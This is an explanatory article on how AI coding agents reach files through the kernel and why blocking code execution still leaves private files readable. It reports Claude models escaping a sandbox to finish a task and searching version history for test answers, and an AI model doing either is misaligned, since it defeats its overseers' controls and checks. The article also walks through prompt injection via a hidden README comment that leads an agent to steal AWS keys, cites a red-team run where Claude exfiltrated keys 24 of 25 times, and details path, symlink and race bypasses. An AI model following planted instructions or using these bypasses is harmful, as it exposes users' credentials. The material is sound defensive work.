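# Sandboxing the tools of AI agents: why blocking code execution leaves files readable, and what kernel-level isolation covers

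## How an agent's tool call reaches a file

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on what the model writes. Given a failing test, a chatbot can only suggest code, while a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI can open the project's files, edit them, run the tests and work from the results. It often does this on the developer's own laptop, which also holds private documents, login keys and passwords for cloud services. A sandbox limits which of these a program can access, whatever the program attempts.

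A sandbox can stop an agent from running arbitrary code, which people often describe as its purpose, and still completely fail to prevent the theft of a private file. The reason is the route a request takes from the model's text to the disk and back.

### From the model's text to the kernel

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an arrangement in which the model emits a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments. The agent program, which is the ordinary software around the model, carries out the request and returns the result, so the model itself never runs anything. A few tools, such as web search, run on the model provider's servers and have no access to the user's disk. Shell commands and file edits usually run on the user's side, where they can reach private files.

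Suppose a developer, Ana, starts a coding agent in `~/code/app`, which becomes its workspace, and asks it to fix a failing test. (The tilde stands for her home directory, `/home/ana`.) The model first calls the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of that file. In Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation, such a call is a short block of structured text with the tool's name, an identifier and the command. The agent program passes the command to a shell process that it keeps alive for the whole session, so the working directory and the environment variables (named settings that programs hand down to the programs they start) persist from one call to the next.

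The shell starts a new process, a running instance of a program, for `cat`. Neither the shell nor `cat` can access the disk directly. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can open files, start programs and send network traffic. A program must request each of these actions through a system call, which the Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". To open a file, `cat` uses the system call `openat` and supplies a path and an access mode: read-only, write-only or read-write.

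*path_resolution(7)* describes how the kernel finds the file. The kernel starts from the root directory if the path begins with a slash and otherwise, usually, from the process's working directory. It then looks up the path one component at a time, following any symbolic links, which are files that point to other paths. The process needs search permission on every directory along the way. When the kernel reaches the file, it compares the process's user ID with the file owner's and picks one of three sets of permission bits: the owner's, the group's or everyone else's. Each set has separate bits for reading, writing and executing. The call succeeds if the read bit in the chosen set is on and otherwise fails with the error "Permission denied".

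A successful call returns a file descriptor, a small number that the process uses for everything it does with the file afterwards. The kernel checks the permission bits when a process opens the file, not at each read, so tightening them later does not affect a descriptor that a process already holds. According to *open(2)*, the descriptor keeps referring to the same file even if someone later deletes the path or points it somewhere else. By default, it also stays open when the process replaces itself with another program.

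`cat` reads the bytes and prints them. The agent program collects the output, wraps it in a tool result, adds it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting another tool. Errors such as "Permission denied" also reach the model as text, and the model may try another route in its next call. If the model runs on a provider's servers, sending the conversation moves the file's contents off Ana's laptop before any attacker has done anything with them.

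To read a file, the model might use `cat`, `grep`, a Python script or a file-viewing tool built into the agent program. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that almost every attempt to read stored data goes through the `read` system call. Memory mapping is the exception, and even a program that maps a file into memory normally has to open it first. Enforcing limits in the kernel is attractive mainly because a rule about opening a file covers every program subject to it, while a rule about `cat` would miss the other tools.

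### Whose permission the kernel checks

The check depends on the user ID that `cat` runs under. A child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, as *credentials(7)* specifies, and ordinarily keeps them when it starts a different program. (Certain programs with a special permission bit switch to another ID, but `cat` is not one of them.) Ana logged in, her terminal started the agent program, the agent program started the shell, and the shell started `cat`, so they all run under Ana's user ID. The permission bits therefore allow a command from the agent to read any file that Ana can read.

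This is called ambient authority, which is access that a process has because of the user it runs as, without anyone having granted it for the task. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) gives a working definition for coding agents, in which naming a resource is enough to act on it. The kernel does not check whether the command has anything to do with the failing test, or whether it came from Ana's request or from a sentence in some file.

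Checking file access by user account is an old design decision. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces it to the access list, the record attached to each file of who may use it. Such a list has to name its subjects, and someone has to keep the names up to date. That is hard when processes constantly appear and vanish, so systems group processes under user accounts, which rarely change. On such a system, a file name identifies a file but carries no permission; the system grants permission by separately looking up who is making the request. Miller, Yee and Shapiro prefer systems in which a program receives references that both identify a resource and authorize its use, so that a program without the reference cannot reach the resource. A file descriptor, unlike a path, is a little like such a reference.

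Unix permissions protect Ana's files reasonably well from other people with accounts on the same machine, but they do little to protect them from programs she starts, including an agent. They protect even less if she runs the agent as root, the administrator account. Linux divides root's power into separate privileges called capabilities, and two of these override the permission checks on reading files.

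Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for counterparts in current agents. They found none for 65, most of them protections. One of the missing mechanisms was an identity for the agent separate from its user's. Most of these verdicts rest on documentation and analysis, but the group also ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. When an agent delegated work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent could write outside the workspace if and only if its parent could, in all 45 runs.

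Another experiment shows that a user's read access covers more than files on disk. Under all three products, a process could read the environment variables of the same user's other processes, where developers often keep secret keys. When asked to read such a key, the agent in Codex CLI printed it in five of five runs, and the agent in Claude Code did so in four of five. Gemini CLI's agent masked the key each time before printing it. Li and colleagues attribute that difference to the model's behavior, since no barrier had stopped the read. They also acknowledge that approval prompts and sandboxes limit how much of the user's authority an agent can use, and products differ widely in how strict those limits are by default.

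### Four powers that sandboxes treat separately

"Access to the computer" covers at least four powers, and the kernel receives a different request for each.

| Power | Main system calls | Ordinary use in Ana's session |
|---|---|---|
| Running programs | `execve` | starting the test suite |
| Reading files | `openat` in a read mode, then `read` | looking at the README |
| Writing files | `openat` in a write mode, then `write` | saving the corrected code |
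| Sending data out | `socket`, `connect`, `sendto` | requesting a missing package |

Bouras and colleagues sort an agent's tools by three effects (read, write and execute). They call execution the broadest because an unrestricted shell command can also read secrets, install packages and reach the network. Blocking execution does not necessarily remove these other abilities, though people easily confuse them with execution because an agent with unrestricted execution usually has them all.

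Products differ in what their sandboxes restrict. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a sandbox for Claude Code in which commands may read files, may write only inside the workspace and have no network access by default. A developer who hears only that the agent is "sandboxed" could easily assume, wrongly, that it can't read files.

An agent can also use one power to gain another. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of that sandbox, argues that limits on files and limits on the network each fail without the other. A compromised agent with open network access can send out any key it manages to read, and one with open file access can escape the sandbox and gain network access. For example, it can change a file that an unrestricted program later loads, so the ability to write files also lets it run programs. A sandbox therefore has to address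 each power separately and then in combination with the others.

### Who or what misuses the access

This matters mainly because agents sometimes do things their users don't want, or shouldn't want. Anthropic classifies these failures by where the harmful action originates.

A harmful tool call may start with the user, who can be malicious but is more often careless. People tell agents to skip a check they find annoying, or approve a destructive command they do not understand. Asking for confirmation helps less than one would hope. Claude Code's users approved roughly 93 percent of the permission prompts they saw.

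The model may also take a harmful action that no one requested. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. The company believes that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions. This is a reason to doubt that better models will make sandboxes unnecessary.

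The remaining source is an outside attacker. The characteristic attack on agents is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read and the model follows them. Bouras and colleagues list places to plant instructions in a coding session, namely README files, instruction files that load automatically, skill files (reusable prompt templates stored with a project), comments in source code and command output. Their opening case is a doctored test that prints an official-looking notice about a changed signing key, with instructions to install the new key, which belongs to the attacker. The notice contains no suspicious command that a filter could catch.

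Injection works because the agent program gives the model everything as one sequence of text, including Ana's request and the contents of `README.md`. Current models, as Pirch and colleagues note, cannot reliably tell instructions from data. Security researchers call this general situation the confused deputy, in which a program with more access than its caller is led to use that access on the caller's behalf. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Norm Hardy's 1988 account of it to coding agents. The agent takes instructions both from the person who installed it and from whatever file or tool description it read last.

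Attackers' success rates vary widely with the model and the attack. Bouras and his co-authors tested agents on five small repair tasks, with instructions planted in five kinds of places. Under the three baseline setups, the agents carried out the planted action in 33 to 47 of 75 runs. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic puts the attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 at about 0.1 percent for a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent after a hundred adaptive attempts. Training evidently helps a lot, but an attacker who can plant text in a popular package gets many attempts and needs only one success to steal a key.

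### The running example

A contributor to Ana's project has added a comment to `~/code/app/README.md` that is hidden in the file's normal web view. The comment instructs any AI agent to read `~/.aws/credentials` and send the contents to an outside address as part of "environment setup". The credentials file holds the keys Ana's tools use to log in to Amazon's cloud service, and anyone with those keys can act there as Ana.

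The agent reads the README, as it should, and the hidden instruction enters the conversation. The model follows it and emits a tool call to read the credentials file. Ana has correctly set the permission bits so that only her account can read the file, but they don't block this read because the process that opens the file runs under her account. The keys come back as a tool result, and a second tool call sends them elsewhere.

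No step of this exploits a software flaw. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar attack, in which instructions in a project's documentation lead an agent with shell access to run commands that steal keys from the environment variables. Anthropic tested an even closer case in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work and included a request to read `~/.aws/credentials`, encode the contents and post them to an external address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Those instructions came through the user, and a model has good reason to trust what its user types. This makes the attack easier than one that relies on a comment in a README, so the result is weak evidence of how often a hidden comment would work. It does show that an ordinary user account has no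 safeguard that stops the theft once the model complies.

A sandbox can prevent credential theft through an agent. When Pirch and colleagues tried to collect stored credentials through four general-purpose agents, the attack succeeded against OpenClaw, which uses no sandbox by default, and failed against the three that had some form of sandbox.

The attempt to steal Ana's keys is the test for each mechanism from here on, assuming the model has already followed the comment. The attempt succeeds if a process acting for the agent can get the contents of `~/.aws/credentials` and those contents can reach the attacker.

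## Why blocking code execution leaves files readable

Suppose Ana forbids her agent to run code of its own choosing, and the rule works perfectly. The hidden comment still leads the model to look for `~/.aws/credentials`, and the model can probably still get it. The kernel handles reading and execution separately, so a process that is already running, such as the agent program, can open and read the file without starting another program.

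### What the kernel counts as execution

On Linux, new machine code reaches the processor by two main routes. The usual one is the system call `execve`, which takes the path of a program file. The kernel checks that the calling process has execute permission for that file, then replaces the program the process was running with the new one and starts it.

A running process can also add code to its own memory. Memory is divided into small blocks called pages, and each page has a flag that determines whether the processor may run its contents as instructions. A process sets this flag with the system calls `mmap` and `mprotect`. Ordinary programs do this whenever they load a shared library, and a browser's JavaScript engine does it for the machine code it generates at runtime.

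Blocking code execution leaves files readable because reading a file doesn't require executing its contents. The `read` call copies the file's bytes into a memory page with the execute flag off, and the processor never runs them. A thief can still steal keys this way, because they are valuable as text and only need to be copied.

The permission bits on Ana's disk control reading and executing separately. A credentials file normally has the owner's read and write bits on and every execute bit off, so the kernel won't execute it for anyone, but Ana's programs can still read it. Conversely, if a compiled program has its execute bit on and its read bit off, Linux will run it for a user who can't read it.

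Newer parts of the kernel keep the same distinction. Landlock is a Linux feature that lets an unprivileged process limit which files it and its children may use. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) lists separate rights for `EXECUTE` ("Execute a file") and `READ_FILE` ("Open a file with read access"). A program that sets up a Landlock policy first lists the kinds of action to restrict, then adds exceptions. Suppose Ana's agent program lists only execution and makes an exception for `/usr`, which holds the system's own programs. A binary that the agent downloads into the workspace will not start, but `cat` will, because it is in `/usr/bin`. Landlock will not stop `cat` from opening the keys, because the policy does not restrict reading.

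The kernel also opens a program's file to run it, and it marks that kind of open with an internal flag. A commit message in the *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst* advises security modules to check for this flag when controlling execution. A module that follows this advice will rightly allow ordinary reads of the same file, which don't carry the flag.

### Scripts that run by being read

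"Execution" has a broader meaning for developers than it does in the kernel. If an agent writes a Python script and Python runs it, most people would say that the agent ran code, but the kernel may have handled the script only as a file that Python read.

Whether blocking execution stops a script depends on how the agent starts it. With `./fix.py`, the shell passes the script itself to `execve`. The kernel checks the script's execute permission, then starts the interpreter named in its first line. With `python3 fix.py`, the kernel executes only `python3`, a system program that everyone may run. Python then opens `fix.py` for reading, like any data file, and runs the code in it. This works even if the script's execute bit is off, the workspace is mounted with `noexec`, or Landlock's `EXECUTE` right is withheld from the workspace. With `python3 -c`, the code is passed as an argument, so there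 is no script file to protect.

Ana could block the interpreters themselves, but there are a lot of them. Besides Python and the shell, `awk`, `make` and most test runners take instructions from files. Her agent also needs at least one of them, since its job is to fix a failing test. The test suite is a program that the agent may edit, so if it can run the tests, it can run any code it writes. For most coding work, a true ban on arbitrary code isn't possible, and what people call one is usually a list of approved commands.

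Linux 6.14, released in 2025, gave interpreters a way to check whether the kernel would allow a script to be executed. The interpreter opens the script and calls `execveat`, a variant of `execve`, with the flag `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`. The kernel makes the same checks it would make before executing the file, then returns the result without executing it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check*, the main purpose is to make `./script.sh` and `sh script.sh` lead to the same result.

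Two settings on the process determine how the interpreter should use the result of the check. With `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE` set, it should interpret only files that pass. With `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE` set, it should reject commands that a user types in or supplies as an argument, though it may still accept commands from an open file that passes the check. Both are off by default, in which case a cooperating interpreter makes the check but ignores the result. Administrators can log these checks to find out what a strict policy would break before they turn it on.

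The policy covers only interpreters that make the call, because the kernel can't detect whether a process that has just read some text is about to follow it as instructions. Shared libraries need the same check, since a user can otherwise set an environment variable that makes an approved program load unapproved code. The policy also makes sense only if untrusted users can't modify the files it approves.

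Someone can also change a script after an interpreter has checked it. The kernel prevents other processes from opening a script for writing while it runs directly, but it doesn't protect a file that an interpreter has only checked. *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, a set of kernel patches proposed in August 2025, would let an interpreter prevent other processes from writing to the script.

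Even if all of this worked, it would do little to protect Ana's keys. The check controls which scripts may run but doesn't restrict which files they may open. The kernel documentation gives Python on a server as an example of an interpreter that can access arbitrary files, and an approved Python script keeps that access. In the simplest version of the theft, the agent runs no script and reads `~/.aws/credentials` with `cat`, which is an approved program.

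### Programs that open files on request

A stricter rule would stop the agent from running any command, including `cat`. The agent could still use the tools that the agent program carries out itself, and most coding agents have one for reading files.

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that in Claude Code, the operating system's sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start. The Read, Edit and Write tools run outside it and rely on Claude Code's permission rules. If Ana removed the shell tool, the agent could still call Read with the path of her credentials file. Unless a permission rule blocked the call, the agent program could then open the file with `openat` under her account.

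The direct fix is a deny rule for Read that covers `~/.aws`. Claude Code merges the rule's paths into the sandbox's configuration, so the rule also restricts shell commands. The sandbox has its own `denyRead` setting, but Anthropic describes it as a block on subprocesses, so it may not restrict the built-in Read tool. Ana can also run the entire Claude Code process in a sandbox, using a separate Anthropic package, so that the operating system restricts the built-in tools as well.

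In all four general-purpose agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the software that processed incoming text ran at the same privilege level as the software that enforced file access. An attacker who finds a flaw in such an agent's software can get past its file rules without a shell, which strengthens the case for an outer sandbox.

An agent with an SQL query tool but no shell may still be able to read files through a database server, though this route is less obvious. PostgreSQL, a widely used database server, can read ordinary files as well as its own tables. Its *file_fdw* module presents a file on the server as a table, or runs a program there and presents the output as a table.

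PostgreSQL 11 introduced separate roles for reading server files, writing them and running programs, which only superusers could do before (Paquier, 2018). According to PostgreSQL's documentation, a user who is not a superuser needs the reading role to define a table from a file through the file_fdw module, and the program role to define one from a program's output. An administrator who grants a user only the reading role therefore stops that user from running programs but still lets them read any file that the server's account can read.

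The fix is to withhold that role as well, and to stop connecting the agent as a superuser, a common shortcut on development machines. Without the role, PostgreSQL's built-in file functions let a user reach only files in the database's own directory and its log directory, according to a passage lubaczewski quotes in *pg_read_server_files doesn't let me use pg_ls_dir() or pg_read_file?*.

PostgreSQL opens files as the user it runs as, so this exposes Ana's keys only if that user can read them. If the server runs under a dedicated `postgres` account, the permission bits on `~/.aws/credentials` block the read. If Ana started the server from her own terminal, it runs as her and can read the keys.

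### Documents and data that name a file

An agent's file tool and a database both receive explicit requests to read something. In some formats, an ordinary input file can contain the request, and the program that processes the input opens the named file as part of its job. The agent's tool call may then just be "convert this document", with no suspicious path in it.

XML, a text format for structured data, lets a document include the contents of other files. The document declares an external entity, which is a name that stands for the contents of a file or web address, and a parser that supports the feature replaces the name with those contents. The text of a local file can therefore enter the parsed document and may appear in a converted copy or an error message. XML has no commands that start programs, so blocking code execution does not prevent this. Turning off external entities in the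 parser does, and many libraries now do so by default. Python's SAX parser, for example, has not processed external general entities by default since version 3.7.1.

LaTeX is a clearer case, because its maintainers restricted execution and chose to leave reading open. It is a typesetting system for technical documents, built on TeX, and every LaTeX document is a program in TeX's macro language. The language has commands for reading other files, which authors use to split a book into chapters, and a separate command for running shell commands.

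The manual for Web2c, a widely used implementation of TeX, gives separate defaults for running programs, writing files and reading files. Since 2009, a document can by default run only a short list of approved helper programs. Users can turn shell commands off completely, which the manual recommends for websites that accept documents from strangers. The default setting is "paranoid" for writing files but "any" for reading them. A document compiled with shell commands off can therefore still read the files its user can read and print them in the finished PDF.

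This default was kept deliberately. In June 2005, Küster (2005) forwarded a bug report to the mailing list of TeX Live, a large TeX distribution. The report pointed out that LaTeX code could read any file that the person running it could read, including private SSH keys. It also described how an attacker might exploit this by getting a victim to compile a document and send back the result unread. Two months later, Preusse (2005) reported agreeing with the person who had filed the bug that the default did not really need to change and that a warning in the configuration file would be enough. The Web2c manual of January 2025 still lists "any" as the default.

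*Are Text-Only Data Formats Safe?* (Checkoway, Shacham and Rescorla, 2010) tested thirteen websites that compile LaTeX for visitors, trying to read only harmless files such as the one that holds the server's name. Eleven let a document read files, though one of these allowed access only to the submitted input and files that the compilation had produced. Many operators had tried to filter out dangerous commands by name, but the filters mostly failed because TeX lets an author write the same command in many ways and add-on packages provide more commands for reading files.

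The two services that resisted used different defenses. MathTran rewrote TeX's basic commands to allow only typesetting. ScribTeX set TeX's reading option to "paranoid", which stops a document from reading files in parent directories, and also ran TeX in an operating-system jail that contained only the files it needed. Checkoway and colleagues favor the jail because it works regardless of the details of TeX. A decade later, *Can You Accept LaTeX Files from Strangers?* (2021) examined services using a LaTeX package that collects data about the system and hides it in the PDF. It found that services used either sandboxes or restrictions on commands, that the restrictions were harder to set up, and that one service was still too permissive.

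If Ana's project includes a LaTeX manual, an attacker who can change its source may not need to persuade the model of anything. When the agent builds the documentation, LaTeX copies the keys into a PDF in the workspace, where the agent is allowed to read any file. No tool call has to include the path `~/.aws`.

The same pattern occurred in Keras, a library for building and running machine-learning models. A saved Keras model can contain small pieces of Python code, so loading a stranger's model could mean running a stranger's program. Keras has a safe mode that blocks this, which developers could easily mistake for general protection. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* reproduces the Keras error message, which states that such objects carry "a potential risk of arbitrary code execution" and are disallowed by default.

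NIST's *CVE-2025-12058 Detail*, published in the US agency's vulnerability database in October 2025, describes a Keras flaw that could expose files without running the attacker's code. The flaw was in a layer that uses a vocabulary to convert words to numbers. A model file can specify this vocabulary as a file path. When someone loaded a malicious model, Keras opened the file at that path, even with safe mode on, and stored its contents in the model. An attacker who could access the loaded model could then retrieve them. The same option accepted network addresses, so a model file could also make the victim's machine send requests. GitLab's *CVE-2025-12058* (2025) lists every version before 3.12.0 as affected and 3.12.0 as the fix.

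That fix closed only one way of reading files. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1669* (February 2026) describes another, through the files that hold a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Their format, HDF5, lets their data be stored in a separate file, and Keras followed the reference to any file the user could read. The advisory says safe mode "only guards object deserialization", the step that rebuilds a model's parts from their saved descriptions, and does not cover loading weights. Keras fixed the flaw in versions 3.12.1 and 3.13.2.

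In July, *CVE-2026-12480* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reported that the repair had missed another HDF5 feature with a similar effect. Versions 3.12.2 and 3.14.1 fixed this flaw, which could expose only other HDF5 files, not a text file like Ana's.

Safe mode may have blocked the code it was meant to block in all three cases, but the loader itself read the files, using features its developers had written for legitimate purposes. Patching such features one at a time is necessary but slow, and each patch protects only the program that receives it. Limiting which files the loading process can open would have stopped all three reads of private files, including those nobody had discovered yet.

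### Code that runs without access to files

Code can also run without access to files, as it can in WebAssembly, a compact instruction format originally for web browsers. Developers can compile programs written in C, Rust and other languages into this format. A compiled program, called a module, can perform any computation but cannot make system calls. It works in its own block of memory and can interact with the outside world only through functions that the surrounding software, the runtime, has given it.

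For programs outside the browser, a standard called WASI defines a common set of such functions. To open a file under WASI, a module must supply a directory descriptor it already holds and a path relative to that directory. Whoever starts the module gives it its initial directories. If Ana's agent runs a module without giving it a directory, even a malicious module has no way to refer to `~/.aws/credentials`. This is close to the design that Miller, Yee and Shapiro prefer.

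What the module can read therefore depends on what Ana gives it. If she gives it `~/code/app`, it can read the project, and the runtime has to make sure that no relative path or symbolic link leads out of that directory. If she gives it her whole home directory, it can also read her keys. It can read them too if she adds her own convenience function that reads any path the module names.

The runtime provides the protection, but it has all of Ana's access, so a flaw in it could expose the keys again. WebAssembly also doesn't suit many existing projects, because their tests need to start other programs and load native libraries.

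In this case, a kernel-level ban on new code would block the safer program and allow the riskier one. Wasmtime, a popular WebAssembly runtime, normally translates a module into machine code and needs executable memory to run it. The ban would stop Wasmtime from running a module that can't open any files, but a LaTeX compiler that was already running could still read the keys. Kernel developers make a related judgment about interpreters in the Linux kernel documentation, where they treat a JavaScript engine in a browser as a lesser concern than Python on a server because the browser should already have sandboxed the engine.

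### The four combinations

Ana therefore has to decide separately whether to block code and whether to block reads. In the table below, "code blocked" means that the agent can't start commands or scripts of its choice, but the agent program and its built-in tools still work. "Reads blocked" means that no process acting for the agent can open private files outside the workspace. Programs can still read the system's own files, which most of them need in order to start.

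| Code | Private files | The attempt on `~/.aws/credentials` | The job Ana gave the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| allowed | readable | Any command or script can read the keys, and another can send them if the network is open. | The agent can run the tests. |
| blocked | readable | A file tool, a database or a document can still deliver the keys. Sending them takes another tool, such as one that fetches web pages. | The agent can edit the code but can't test it. |
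| allowed | blocked | The agent can try any program it likes, and each one fails to open the file. | The agent can run tests that need only the project and system files. |
| blocked | blocked | The read fails, and the agent has few other ways to try. | The agent can edit the code but can't test it. |

For a coding agent, allowing code and blocking reads is clearly better than the reverse, because it protects the keys and lets the agent do its work. Blocking code while allowing reads removes most of the agent's usefulness and still exposes the file. With Ana's keys, an attacker who can't run code on her laptop may still be able to start machines in Amazon's cloud and run programs there at her expense.

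Still, a read barrier is harder to enforce when the agent can run code. A hostile program can try thousands of variations of an attack in a minute. It can search for copies of the keys in environment variables or in the project itself, get a service outside the sandbox to fetch the file, or attack the kernel. The barrier has to withstand all of this and cover every process that acts for the agent, including the built-in file tools.

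Blocking execution is worthwhile because it makes most of these attacks much harder. An attacker who is limited to a file viewer can't search the whole disk in one step, install a program that survives the session, use the shell to delete Ana's work, or make the precise sequence of system calls that many kernel exploits need. In the Keras cases, safe mode did not protect the files, but it may well have prevented the attacker from running a program on the victim's machine.

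The benefit of blocking code execution lasts only if the agent can't create something that another program will execute. Checkoway and colleagues demonstrated this on Windows XP with a TeX distribution that put no limits on where a document could write. Their document placed a script in the folder of programs that start at login. TeX didn't start any program itself, but Windows ran the script the next time the user logged in.

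Banning code execution also makes it possible to list every tool the agent can use to read files. An agent that can run arbitrary code can always write a new program to read a file, so the limit has to be in the kernel. Without arbitrary code, Ana's agent may have only one or two built-in tools that read files, each taking a path as an argument. The agent program can check that path before it opens anything, and the safety of her keys then depends on whether it does so correctly.

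## Path and command checks inside the agent program

An agent program can check each tool call against a list of rules before running it. In Claude Code, a rule names a tool and may add a path, a command or a web domain. Deny rules block a call, ask rules prompt the user, and allow rules let the call run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code checks them in that order and applies the first match, so a general permission to read files can't override a deny rule for `~/.aws`. The agent program enforces the rules, rather than the model, so they still apply after the model has followed the hidden comment in Ana's README.

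Ana would write her rule as `Read(~/.aws/**)`, where the two asterisks cover everything below the directory. Writing the full path as `Read(/home/ana/.aws/**)` would give her no protection, because a single leading slash in these rules means the project's root. The rule would cover a nonexistent directory inside `~/code/app`. An absolute path needs two leading slashes. Claude Code's sandbox settings can be in the same file, but Anthropic's documentation says that a single leading slash in those settings means an absolute path.

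Even a correctly written rule checks only a string, which the kernel then resolves to a file. The rule protects Ana's keys only if the agent program correctly predicts which file that will be.

### How a permitted path leads to a private file

Suppose the agent program should let its file tools read only inside `/home/ana/code/app`. The simplest check is whether the requested path begins with that string. The path `/home/ana/code/app/../../.aws/credentials` passes, but each `..` moves up one directory, so it leads to the keys in `/home/ana/.aws/credentials`. Resolving the `..` parts before the comparison solves that problem. But `/home/ana/code/app-old/notes.txt` still passes, because the neighboring directory's name begins with `app`. A correct check compares whole path components, so it treats `app` and `app-old` as different names.

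Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported this mistake in two Anthropic products in 2025. One was the Filesystem server, which gives agents file tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models. The server is meant to confine agents to allowed directories. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), a path that merely shared a prefix with an allowed directory could give access to files outside that directory. Version 2025.7.1 fixed the flaw.

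GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) traces the flaw in the other product, Claude Code, to prefix matching where the program should have compared canonical (fully resolved) paths. An attacker needed a way to get text into the model's context and a directory whose path began with the working directory's path, or the ability to create one. The agent could then access files outside the working directory. Version 0.2.111 fixed this. The flaw alone would not have exposed Ana's keys, since `/home/ana/.aws` doesn't begin with `/home/ana/code/app`, but it could have exposed an old copy of the project with passwords in it.

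Even a careful comparison of path components can't catch symbolic links that lead outside the workspace. Git stores such links like any other project file, so a contributor can add one called `docs/setup.txt` that points to a file outside the project. The link's own path is inside the workspace, but the kernel follows the link to the outside file. Beber found that the Filesystem server had this problem too. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes how a link inside an allowed directory could give access to files the user never meant to share. The same release fixed it.

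Other developers have made the same mistake. The MCP server fast-filesystem-mcp cleaned up each path with a function called `path.resolve()`, which does not handle symbolic links, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-67364* (2026). Another server, filesystem-mcp, resolved links only after approving the path. The function that read the file then followed the link automatically, according to GCVE's *GHSA-77JM-6QR9-XF3J* (2026). In June 2026, AWS disclosed that the software behind its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, lacked a check for symbolic links, and identified a release that fixed the problem (*CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*, 2026).

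Links can also get around deny rules. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) reported in October 2025 that Claude Code could read a file its user had explicitly denied if it had access to a link to that file. Four months later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) also reported that Claude Code could read denied files through links. *CVE-2026-25724 Detail*, in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists versions before 2.1.7 as affected. This kind of flaw can easily return because every part of a program that opens files needs the check, and a repair may miss one.

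Claude Code now checks both a symbolic link and the file it points to. An allow rule applies only if both match, and otherwise Claude Code asks the user. A deny rule applies if either matches.

A file can have several names with no symbolic link between them. A hard link is a second directory entry for the same file, and neither entry is the original, so resolving the path returns the name the program started with. If Ana's keys and the workspace are on the same filesystem, a command running as Ana can usually create a hard link in the workspace to her keys. A bind mount makes an existing directory appear at a second path. Linux's `/proc` directory, which contains information about running processes, has "magic links" that lead directly to files those processes have open. On a Mac, the filesystem ignores letter case by default, so `~/.AWS` and `~/.aws` are the same directory.

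A file can have several names, and a deny rule protects it only if the rule covers all of them. A rule that allows only paths inside the workspace blocks most names its author never thought of, but it still allows access to a protected file through a hard link inside the workspace.

The agent program can also identify the file correctly and still open the wrong one. For example, it checks a path, finds an ordinary project file and approves the call, but another process replaces the file with a link to the keys before the program opens the path. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. NVD's *CVE-2026-44113 Detail* describes such a race in OpenClaw. An attacker who swapped links during file operations could read files outside the directory the sandbox was supposed to expose. Version 2026.4.22 fixed the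 flaw.

Exploiting a race requires a second process to swap the file at the right moment, and a model that makes one tool call at a time is too slow to do this. But if the agent is allowed to run code, it can start a background script that swaps the file back and forth thousands of times while the model keeps calling the file tool until one attempt succeeds.

### Resolving, checking and opening the same file

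The agent program should first resolve every `..` in the path and follow every link to its final target, then check that the result lies inside the workspace, and finally open the same file it checked. Anthropic cites this order as a lesson from Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. If the program checked a path before resolving its links, a link in a shared folder could lead outside that folder.

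The hardest step is opening the same file that was checked. A lecture on agent permissions, UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, warns that "A path string is not a filesystem boundary" and gives a short Python function that resolves a path and rejects it if it lies outside the permitted directory. This prevents both `..` and links from leading outside that directory. However, the function returns a path, which the kernel must look up again when the caller opens the file, and the file at that path may have changed in the meantime. The lecture recommends keeping an operating-system sandbox underneath in case such a check fails.

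One remedy is to open the file before checking it. The file descriptor keeps referring to the same file, so the program can get the file's location from the kernel and close the file without reading it if that location isn't allowed. If the location is allowed, the program must read through that descriptor rather than open the path again.

Linux 5.6 and later can do all of this in one step with the system call `openat2`. The caller supplies a directory descriptor, a path, and flags that restrict how the kernel resolves the path. With the flag `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the call fails if any component of the path leads outside the directory, according to Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*. The kernel checks this while it looks up the file, so there is no gap between checking the path and opening the file. Aleksa Sarai, who proposed the kernel change, said programs that unpack archives were an obvious use,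 because an archive from a stranger can contain the same kinds of hostile paths.

Suppose Ana's agent program opens `/home/ana/code/app` when it starts and uses that descriptor, with `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, for every file the model asks to read.

| Path in the tool call | Result |
|---|---|
| `README.md` | The file opens. |
| `/home/ana/.aws/credentials` | The call fails, because the flag rules out absolute paths. |
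| `../../.aws/credentials` | The call fails when the lookup leaves the workspace. |
| `docs/setup.txt`, a symbolic link to the keys | The call fails when the link leads out of the workspace. |
| `docs/../README.md`, while another process moves directories | The file opens, or the call fails with an error that invites a retry. |
| `notes.txt`, a hard link to the keys | The keys open. |

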